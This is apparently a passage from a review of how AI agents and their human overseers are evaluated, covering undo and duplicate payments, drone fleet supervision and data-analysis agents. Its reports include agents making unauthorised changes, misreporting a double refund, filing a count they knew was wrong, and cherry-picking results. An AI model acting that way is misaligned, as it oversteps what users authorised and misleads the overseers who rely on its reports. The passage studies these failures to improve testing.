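Rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original, which removed both edits. A merge that used the saved original to separate the two sets of changes kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. A test that only compared the restored file with the original would score the full restore as completely successful, even though it deleted the other person's work.

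#### Payments that happen twice

Restoring an agent's files doesn't retract an email or cancel a payment. It can even lead to a second payment, because the restored agent has no memory of the first.

The same thing can happen without a rollback. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200, and the payment company takes the money but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this fault in 12 tasks, running each trial once normally and once with the confirmation lost. Agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 47% of the trials they had completed normally. When the software simply retried after an error, 53% of the trials produced a duplicate effect.

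The usual protection is an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With keys, success on the subscription renewals rose from 40% to 100%. But only three of the 12 services tested recognised keys, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45%. The main results come from two small models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal and faulty runs with newer commercial models.

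Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request on each attempt, so a key calculated from the request may not match the earlier one. The software around the agent could avoid this by assigning one key to the intended payment and reusing it for every attempt. If the service doesn't support keys, the agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

### Compensation and irreversible effects

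*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces compensation, which offsets an effect that can't be erased, to "sagas" in database design. A saga splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car, the software can cancel both bookings. Defining these operations in advance is safer, because a language model that has to work out the right cancellation during an emergency may choose the wrong one or supply the wrong booking number.

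*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that people can reverse, such as typing in a draft, from those they can only compensate for and those they can do neither for. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Some examples show how much these conditions rule out:

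| Agent's mistake | Best repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a private file that has a saved copy | Rollback | Nothing, if nobody has used the file since |
| Charges a customer twice | Refund (compensation) | A bank fee, and days without the money |
| Tells staff that a meeting is cancelled | Correction (compensation) | People who have already changed their plans |
| Emails personal data to a stranger | None | The stranger has the data |
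| Deletes the only copy of an archive | None | The loss of the archive |

It is often hard to tell in advance whether an agent's action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents use by how easily someone could undo their effects. One of the two researchers then reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and the new ratings matched the old in only 75 cases. Most of the changes were towards "harder to undo". A company can sometimes find out whether an action is reversible by performing it on a test copy and trying to reverse it.

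Dokme and colleagues looked in 30 runs for the exact moment when an error became impossible to repair. They could identify it for nine errors, and each time it was the mistaken action itself, so only prevention could have helped. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run, so better recovery skills could help with those.

### Scoring what the agent leaves behind

In one set of personal-app tasks, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place. In some of them, a duplicate payment remained.

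*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores leftover effects separately from task success. Each of its 201 office tasks lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with every change the agent makes. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent oversteps if it also comments on the internal incident ticket. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change.

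That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as unauthorised. The benchmark automatically counts the goal of those tasks as met, so the 4.1% rate for clear requests is a fairer estimate of how often an agent achieves the goal but also makes an unauthorised change. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a change is harmful, and some users would welcome the comment on the ticket.

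A fuller test would record the state of every affected system before the run, log each change during it, and compare the result with what the user wanted. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer $80. It pays the refund twice, notices, and takes one payment back:

| What the test scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal | Met: the customer has received $80 |
| Missing effects | None |
| Duplicate effects | One extra refund, which the agent compensated for |
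| Effects left behind | An extra email and two extra lines on a bank statement |
| Disclosure | Failed: the agent reported a single refund |

This run would get full marks if the test checked only the final balance. The log should come from the payment system, not the agent. The test should also continue for a while after a repair, since agents sometimes undo their own corrections. In one set of tasks in *SecondChance*, agents with a repair plan did so in 13 of the 84 runs where they had corrected the error.

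Testers also need to run each task many times. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that every family of models it tested caused damage, but no task led to damage on every run. If an agent causes damage in 10% of its attempts at a task, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. Twenty runs have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of revealing it at least once.

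## Drone operations

A crashed drone can't be restored from a backup, so its operator has to catch problems while it is still in the air. An operator with one drone usually steers it by hand while watching its camera feed. This takes a lot of concentration because they constantly have to work out which way the drone is facing and how to move the sticks to send it where they want. An operator with many drones leaves the flying to software. They launch the drones, follow them on a map, change their routes, respond to alerts and sometimes fly one by hand.

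Part 107 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations lets a person fly only one small drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. These rules, called Part 108, would let one person oversee several highly automated drones. The regulations may have changed since then.

Mission scores usually measure how much of an area the drones searched, how many targets they found, how long they took and how often they collided. A mission can score well even if the operator missed a serious problem. Suppose six drones search a forest and one camera freezes. The software still marks that drone's route as covered, so the mission gets a perfect coverage score. The operator may then send rescuers elsewhere, although nobody has looked at a sixth of the forest.

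### How many drones one person can supervise

A common estimate of the limit is "fan-out", which in its simplest form is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a drone keeps working usefully on one instruction, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give that instruction. Dividing activity time by interaction time estimates how many drones one operator can keep busy. If a drone works for two minutes on an instruction that takes 20 seconds to give, one operator can keep six drones busy. The estimate assumes that the drones need attention one at a time, but two of them may lose their GPS signal at once. It also doesn't measure whether the operator knows what the busy drones are doing.

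In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured both productivity and awareness. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of a city centre with the drones moving through it. They inspected five simulated buildings with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

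| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet, out of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

(The fleet totals are the averages per drone multiplied by the number of drones.)

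Coverage was highest with 15 drones, but the pilots knew much less about the state of their drones with ten than with five. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. Their results support five better than ten, because most of the loss of awareness came between those two numbers. The lower productivity per drone at 15 is weaker evidence of overload, because 532 points shared among 15 drones leaves only about 35 each.

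The pilots also worked differently with larger fleets. One said that with few drones he changed their routes to finish the smaller buildings first, but with many he concentrated on keeping them all safe. That is understandable, since seven minutes divided among 15 drones leaves 28 seconds for each. Another pilot called five drones comfortable but said 15 was something he would "only do in a simulator". A few people preferred 15 because they covered the most ground.

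The averages are rough because the study had only six pilots. It also had no second interface for comparison, so it can't show whether the 3D model raises the number of drones a person can supervise. GPS faults became more common as the fleet grew, which is realistic, but it means part of the extra workload came from the added faults rather than from having more drones to watch.

Operators can supervise far more vehicles if they give orders to groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises in which one person commanded 100 flying and ground robots. They estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and found that it repeatedly passed the overload threshold. The commander could still carry out missions, but an overloaded commander has little attention left for an unexpected fault. A stricter test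 would inject a fault during one of those peaks, when it would be much harder to handle.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed plan

An operator supervising several vehicles often has to approve or reject plans that an agent proposes. The display may show only the plan, or also the reasons for it and the expected results. Researchers call the fuller display more transparent. If transparency helps, operators should accept more of the good plans and reject more of the bad ones, without needing much more time.

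*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested whether more transparent displays help people judge an agent's recommendations. Participants directed uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 63% of the time. With more transparent displays, participants got better both at accepting the preferred plan when it was right and at rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide, and their workload didn't rise.

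In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result from a similar task. In the first of two experiments, 73 students chose between two vehicles for each of 150 missions. They weighed travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, all of which could change with conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the program gave each criterion. A fuller one also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each criterion and how it calculated the scores. For instance, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a careful operator could catch the mistake.

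In 10% of the missions where the program recommended the right vehicle, it had still made an error too small to change the recommendation. People who rejected the advice as soon as they saw an error would get these missions wrong.

The fuller display made people faster but no more accurate at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In another condition, people could choose the display for each mission. They picked the fuller one 41% of the time. They picked it more often when the mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice didn't improve their accuracy either.

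When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments on this task, however, the fuller display improved accuracy. It also sped up decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. The pooled result is better evidence than a single experiment, but it comes from one research group and one kind of task. In the 2025 version, people made one decision at a time and learned after each mission whether they had been right. Tatasciore and colleagues add that transparency doesn't seem to make up for time pressure or other work, and someone in charge of a fleet usually has both.

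Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that operators catch more bad plans. Suppose 80% of an agent's plans are good, and an operator accepts 80% of the good plans and rejects 60% of the bad ones. The operator is right in 76% of cases. If a fuller display makes the operator accept 95% of the good plans but reject only 40% of the bad ones, accuracy rises to 84%, yet 50% more bad plans get through. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps, but that in some research it made people less accurate because they became too ready to agree.

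The kind of information on a display matters as well as the amount. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which used the same kind of vehicle task, showing the program's reasoning helped people use its advice more accurately, but showing its confidence did not. Perhaps an operator who sees a confidence score has a reason to doubt a plan but doesn't know which part to check. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, similarly found that adding uncertainty to a display didn't raise trust any further. This isn't a flaw in the display, since a good display of uncertainty should lower trust in some plans.

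### Explaining alerts about attacks on drones

Attackers can interfere with a drone's radio link or feed it false signals, and operators use programs to detect this. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some AI experience to review 20 verdicts from such a program, of which 14 were right and six were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. Another had a dashboard with charts of the data behind each verdict, and could change a value to see whether the verdict changed. The third could get the same evidence by asking a language model questions.

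Everyone decided once before using the interface and once after, so the researchers could calculate RAIR (how often people accepted a correction they needed) and RSR (how often they kept a right answer when the program was wrong).

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
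| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved people's accuracy, but the dashboard group did only slightly better than the program alone, which was right on 70% of these alerts, and the conversation group barely beat it. People in the conversation group nearly always gave up a right answer when the program contradicted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the program's fluent answers made its verdicts easier to accept without checking the evidence.

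The other figures point to a smaller problem. If each final answer was a simple yes or no to the program's verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures imply the following acceptance rates:

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 93% | 70% |
| Conversation | 93% | 80% |

By this calculation, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts without making them accept more wrong ones, and the conversation did only modest harm. The RSR figures may exaggerate that harm because they average a separate ratio for each person. Someone who agreed with all six wrong verdicts from the start had no right answers to keep, and counting that person as zero would lower the average. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't show that the conversation was worse than the dashboard.

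Trust ratings would not have helped anyone choose between the two interfaces. They averaged 4.20 with the dashboard and 4.23 with the conversational interface, although RSR was more than twice as high with the dashboard.

### Trust ratings from videos and short trials

Some tests measure trust in drones without having people operate one. *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes tests, developed under a US Army contract, for small drones that work indoors and underground. In the trust test, people read about a mission, such as mapping the ruins of a subway line, then watch a scripted video that shows the operator at work and the view from the drone's camera. After answering questions that check whether they paid attention, they rate the drone on 21 items, nine of which come from Jian and colleagues' trust scale.

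Videos let researchers easily test one feature of a drone at a time. They can replace the sound of a loud drone with that of a quiet one, for example, and collect ratings from many people online. This is a reasonable way to study first impressions. But viewers never decide whether to take over, and they lose nothing if they trust the wrong drone. The drone also follows a script, so the ratings can't show whether people would notice if it became unreliable.

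Norton and colleagues read too much into a video comparison of two drones in their *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2022). The Flyability Elios 2 has a protective cage, and the DJI Mavic 2 Pro doesn't. Viewers were more confident in the caged drone (5.16 against 4.31 out of 7) but also thought it riskier to interact with (3.53 against 2.93). Most of the differences they report are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The caged drone was also louder in the videos, so even the significant differences may not be due to the cage.

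The report nevertheless extends the result to other drones with similar features. It names the Cleo Robotics Dronut and the Vantage Robotics Vesper among the "best in class" for trust because they have propeller protection, although nobody had rated a video of either. A buyer could easily take this to mean that soldiers had used these drones and found them dependable.

Letting people use the system is better, but it doesn't solve the problem if the system never makes a mistake. Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) built a prototype assistant for drone operators searching for casualties after a disaster (*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*). Seven people monitored a simulated mission for about five minutes, with and without the assistant. They rated the assistant's reliability and predictability at an average of 4.64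 out of 5. With the assistant, average mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 and effort from 2.43 to 1.43, on scales from 1 to 5.

Saha and colleagues do not describe any deliberately wrong advice, so the trust score has at least two explanations. The assistant may have been right every time and people recognised this, or it may have made mistakes that nobody noticed in five minutes. The lower workload is also ambiguous, because people save effort both when an assistant does useful work and when they stop checking it. The researchers call the study preliminary and ask readers to treat the results with caution.

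A few seeded errors would help to separate these explanations. In some sessions, the assistant could recommend sending a drone to another sector when the battery reading on the screen was too low for the trip. Researchers could count how many people followed this advice, and how many rejected similar advice when the battery was full. A rating of 4.64 would be worrying if people gave it after following bad advice that led to a forced landing, but much more reassuring if they caught the error and still trusted the assistant for other tasks.

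### When the link or a drone fails

An operator who loses the radio link can't intervene, so the outcome depends on what the drone does by itself. The DECISIVE handbook tests this by jamming the signal. The testers find the drone's radio frequencies, then transmit interference on them while the drone is on the ground, while it hovers and while it turns on the spot. They record whether it switches to another frequency, whether the controls and video still work, whether it lands by itself, and whether it keeps carrying out the last command. A drone that keeps turning on the spot may do no damage, but one that kept flying forward could hit a wall.

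This tests the drone but not the operator. Researchers could extend it by asking operators beforehand what they expect the drone to do, then jamming the link without warning and timing how long they take to notice. A frozen picture may look just like the view from a hovering drone.

A weak signal can also make a drone harder to fly by hand. In one set of example results from the handbook, the picture arrived 2.5 seconds late when the signal passed through three concrete floors. Even at half a metre per second, the drone would be more than a metre beyond where the operator saw it. A drone might therefore pass a takeover test in an open field and fail the same test inside a building.

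#### Faulty members of a swarm

In a swarm, one faulty drone can affect the others. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, simulated six drones, each of which matched its speed to the average of its own and its neighbours' speeds. If five fly at 5 metres per second and a bad motor limits the sixth to 2, the average is 4.5, so the healthy drones slow down too. Pang and Liu propose a repair that gives less weight to information from drones that the operator distrusts.

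Pang and Liu showed people videos of three flights in a row, with one or two faulty drones, and asked whether a fault had occurred. Viewers were right 55% of the time for the first flight, 96% for the second and 89% for the third. The researchers attribute the improvement after the first flight to the fault's effects, which build up and become easier to see. But everyone watched the flights in the same order, so practice may also have helped.

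If the explanation is right, operators will tend to notice a faulty drone only after it has disrupted the swarm. The repair also depends on operators suspecting the right drone. If they distrust a healthy one that has slowed to match its neighbour, the swarm will give less weight to good information. The videos with the repair could not reveal this problem because the researchers had already identified the faulty drones.

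#### Taking over by hand

People sometimes take over from a competent drone because they disagree with its choices. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people played an online game in which a drone searched for targets. The drone could go to either of two places, which differed in weather and number of targets. Players could let it choose, or give up some of their points to choose for it. Half of them believed that another player was making the drone's choices, but a program always made them.

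Among players who knew they were dealing with a program, stated trust alone was a poor predictor of whether they would override the drone. Predictions improved a lot when they also included how capable and how willing to take risks players thought the drone was. Players who preferred the riskier option tended to leave the choice to a drone that seemed willing to take risks, while cautious players tended to override it. Operators may therefore take over even when they trust the drone's ability, so a company that counts takeovers should ask operators for their reasons.

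Players could also mistake caution for skill. One version of the drone succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms, but it tended to choose safe locations, so it still succeeded often. Of the players who knew it was a program, 23% described it as highly capable but conservative, compared with 53% of those who thought a person was in charge. A mission success rate can mislead in the same way, because a poor drone can score well if it gets only easy jobs.

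The game involved no time pressure, so it can help explain why people take over but not how well they do it. The pilots in *FleetScape* faced a more realistic takeover. When a drone lost its GPS signal, a pilot could fly it by camera to an open space and then switch the autopilot back on, while the rest of the fleet carried on by itself. A full test would measure how long the pilot took to select the right drone and whether that drone reached safety. Testers should also question the pilot about the other drones straight afterwards, because a pilot might rescue one drone and miss a low battery on another.

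### Reviewing the flight afterwards

Flight records can show what the operator did as well as what the aircraft did. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used about 200 hours of records from a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed synchronised cockpit video, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's movements, and estimated how much they had trusted the automation at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control.

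The records showed behaviour that a questionnaire at the end of the flight would miss. During take-off, for example, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that turned off the automation while it was still flying. This would appear in a log of takeovers as uninterrupted reliance. On the ground, pilots sometimes took control because the automation drove too slowly. This would appear in the same log as an intervention, even though nobody thought the aircraft was in danger.

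The trust estimates are less reliable than the records. Participants made the estimates long after the flights, when they knew how each flight had ended, and based them partly on when pilots had switched off the automation. The estimates therefore can't prove that low trust caused the takeovers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were not designed for research on trust. A better study would collect brief ratings during quiet parts of the flight and use the video afterwards to find out why the ratings changed.

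Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, argue that evaluations should cover this kind of review as well as mission success. They draw on work with emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. They also want researchers to measure operators' situational awareness, whether their trust matches what the system can do, and how much effort they spend on coordination. One reason is that strong alerts can improve short-term performance while drawing the operator's attention away from everything else. A mission could therefore succeed because of an alert that left the operator unprepared for the next problem.

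This position paper doesn't test whether better scores on these measures lead to fewer accidents. But the prototype that Merritt and colleagues describe illustrates why a review matters. Operators give it instructions in ordinary language, and it shows them the planned drone movements for approval. After each command, a language model writes a summary of what happened, which the system stores and uses to interpret later commands. Suppose the summary says that a drone inspected the whole eastern fence when it had turned back halfway. The next shift would have no reason to send another drone, and the mission would be recorded as a success. To find the error, a reviewer would have to compare the summary with the flight path and the camera images.

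## Data analytics

An analysis agent answers questions about data, such as how much a firm sold in March. It has to interpret the question (does "sold" mean ordered or paid for?), choose the right tables, clean the data, compute the answer and report it. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about demand forecasts for supply chains. Its nine tools include a calculator and tools that query the company's database, work out date ranges and count the rows in a result.

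A drone's operator may see it heading for a wall, but a user can't tell a wrong total from a right one just by looking at it. A database returns an error if the agent misspells a column's name, but not if it picks the wrong column. As *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) points out, a query that runs successfully may still not perform the analysis the user intended.

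### A wrong total from a working query

Suppose a firm pays its sales staff a bonus if the orders delivered in March are worth more than $30,000. It keeps orders in one table and parcels in another. To find the delivered orders, the agent joins the tables, which means matching their rows, here by order number:

| Order | Amount | Delivered parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $10,000 | A |
| 101 | $10,000 | B |
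| 102 | $6,000 | C |
| 103 | $6,000 | D |

Order 101 went out in two parcels, so it appears twice. The agent adds up the amounts and reports $32,000. The three orders were really worth $22,000, so the staff missed the target by $8,000.

The agent needs to reduce the table to one row per order before adding. The obvious fix, adding only the distinct amounts, is also wrong because it counts the two $6,000 orders as one and gives $16,000. An analyst who counted four rows for three orders would spot the problem, but a report that shows only the total gives readers no reason to count the rows.

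### What automated benchmarks score

Many benchmarks ask the agent to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, and compare its result with that of a reference query. Scores on some of these benchmarks are now very high. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on one of them, Spider 2.0-Snow, rose from 23.8% at its release to 96.7% by September 2026. On another, BIRD, the best agent scored 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for people.

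The reference queries are often wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found errors in 62.8% of the 121 reference queries published for Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8% of those in a 498-question part of BIRD. If the unpublished Spider queries are similarly faulty, an agent may have to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes to score 96.7%.

Tomitsuka and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a food delivery company in New York. The agent sees the company's 235 database tables, but only the grader sees what really happened in the simulation, such as which couriers stole orders. The agent has to act on its findings, for example by banning accounts or filing a forecast, and the grader scores the consequences. A task counts as solved if it scores at least 95 out of 100. These are the results for five of the 14 models tested:

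| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | Forecasting score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 35.3 | $4.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 34.6 | $3.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 39.5 | $2.71 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 38.4 | $0.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.3% | 28.4 | 15.8 | $4.52 |

Many of the failures were silent errors. Two thirds of the dashboard tables that had the right structure scored zero for their values. In one task, the agent had to separate members of a discount scheme from other customers. Members whose cards were declined lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed on record for weeks. In 24 failed runs, the agent used the contract dates to identify members, and seven of those runs got every other figure right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol made the same mistake at first, but it compared its list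 with the orders, found 1,057 orders from supposed members who had received no benefit, and started again.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its trace that its count didn't establish the number the question asked for, but filed the count anyway. An operator could have caught this by reading the trace, but not from the filed answer alone.

The simulated company's tables never contradict each other, whereas real companies' tables often do after years of mergers and software changes. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore use the benchmark to compare agents, not to estimate how well those agents would do at a real firm.

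### When several analyses are defensible

Unlike a simulation, real data often can't supply a single right answer. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues then ran AI agents 4,946 times on that question and two others. Another AI rejected a third of the runs for serious faults, but even the approved analyses disagreed. For example, some found that watching television news makes people's policy views fit their ideology better, while others found that it makes them fit worse.

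A benchmark with one reference answer would mark some of these defensible analyses as wrong. It would also give full marks to an agent that tried many methods and happened to report the one whose result matched the reference answer.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) showed in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* how easily an agent can pick a convenient result. They gave agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. In the first round of models, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which result to report. On the immigration question, the gap reached 72% of that between human researchers with opposing views.

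Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined summaries of 40 of these analyses. For 31 of them, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed, so their approval was a fairly weak test. But the main problem was that they saw only the reported model, and they couldn't tell from a sensible model that the agent had chosen it from 100.

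Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If agents try 1,000 plausible analyses and 30 give results at least that extreme, m is 0.03. In the study of human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if researchers picked analyses at random. A low m-value is a reason to ask why someone chose that method, but it doesn't prove the result wrong, because an unusual method is sometimes the best one.

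Operators can also push an agent towards the answer they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable results, and some staff asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant effect. If a product change does nothing and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one. The team now audits finished sessions for such searches. Staff can explore the data freely, but should base launch decisions on measures and a duration fixed before the experiment.

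### How well people check AI analyses

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals check analyses by an AI assistant. In 41 of 52 checks, the professionals began by reading the assistant's explanation or code. They often turned to the data only after noticing a problem. When asked how many items bought in November had been returned, the assistant counted units instead of distinct products. One participant reviewed the original data, but relied on the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. The result matched, so the participant approved the wrong answer. In other checks, the data did expose the error. In a task about Nivea products, for example, another participant noticed from the tables that the assistant had left out the brand "Nivea Men".

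*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) tested whether splitting an analysis into editable steps would help. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each did two tasks with an ordinary chat assistant, two with a new interface that showed the whole plan and its assumptions for editing, and two with another new interface that went through the analysis one step at a time. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help, and told participants that their job was to catch its mistakes.

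In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished when errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat assistant, 10 times with the editable plan and 8 times with the separate steps, differences that could easily be due to chance. Average times ranged from 9 to 11 minutes and also didn't differ significantly. People felt more in control with the new interfaces and found checking easier, but the study doesn't show that they checked better.

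People without technical training miss even more. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of television sales. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for the best performers. Every participant missed some of the serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot. Most also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a less serious flaw that their marketing experience should have helped them catch.

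In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu split the explanations into clear steps and sometimes added alternatives to each step. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this with the original text, eight of nine with clear steps, and four of nine with steps and alternatives. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that extra technical detail can distract people from a simple mistake. On some other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw the alternatives.

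#### Fixing faulty queries with a current model

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people up to 20 minutes to repair each faulty query. With ChatGPT, participants finished 32 of 43 tasks, but nine of the finished queries were wrong. With only a search engine, they finished five of 16, and one of those five queries was correct. Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because each person did only one task without ChatGPT.

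People using ChatGPT ended up with a correct query in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.4, the model most of them used, was right 90% to 100% of the time when it worked alone on the same queries. One reason for the gap is that people often didn't ask the model to fix the query. Only 26% of their prompts asked it to do part of the work, such as finding or fixing the error, and some people deliberately asked for just a hint. People also rarely gave it the full task and the structure of the data.

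Someone who has to maintain a query may have good reason to work through it themselves. But even with ChatGPT's help, people gave only 14 correct answers out of 24 when asked how the queries worked. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes per task understanding the query and 1.3 minutes verifying their repair, and in 29% of tasks they never got as far as verifying it.

People may check AI output even less thoroughly at work. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight of 18 people who make data visualisations said they looked for visible errors in AI output. Only three compared it with the raw data, and two read the code. A check for visible errors would miss a double-counted order, so researchers should include defects that people can find only by comparing a claim with its evidence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) does this. In one of its eight planted defects, the text of a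 notebook described data cleaning that the code did not perform.

### Showing the source or explaining the answer

Some agents extract facts from documents instead of computing them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what helps people check such answers. They asked 162 people to each judge 15 answers about conservation articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

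| Average result | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people who saw explanations caught far fewer wrong answers. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, the averages imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and 40% with the explanations, and accepted about 91%, 84% and 98% of the right ones.

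These rates give a *d′* of about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, so people in all three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones almost equally well. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. That may be tolerable where errors are rare and do little harm, because people given the paragraphs rejected about one right answer in six. For a medical dataset, the paragraphs are the safer choice. For answers that summarised or listed several points, the full article worked better than the explanations.

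Trust was more than a point higher with explanations, although the answers were no better. The design probably exaggerates this danger, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answers. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm.

### What makes an analysis auditable and repeatable

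An auditor who wants to check the March sales figure needs more than the final report:

| What the agent should save | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact queries and code | Nobody can see that the join counted an order twice |
| The version of the data | A later refund changes the total, so the old figure looks like a mistake |
| Assumptions, such as "before refunds" | Two departments report different totals and both think they are right |
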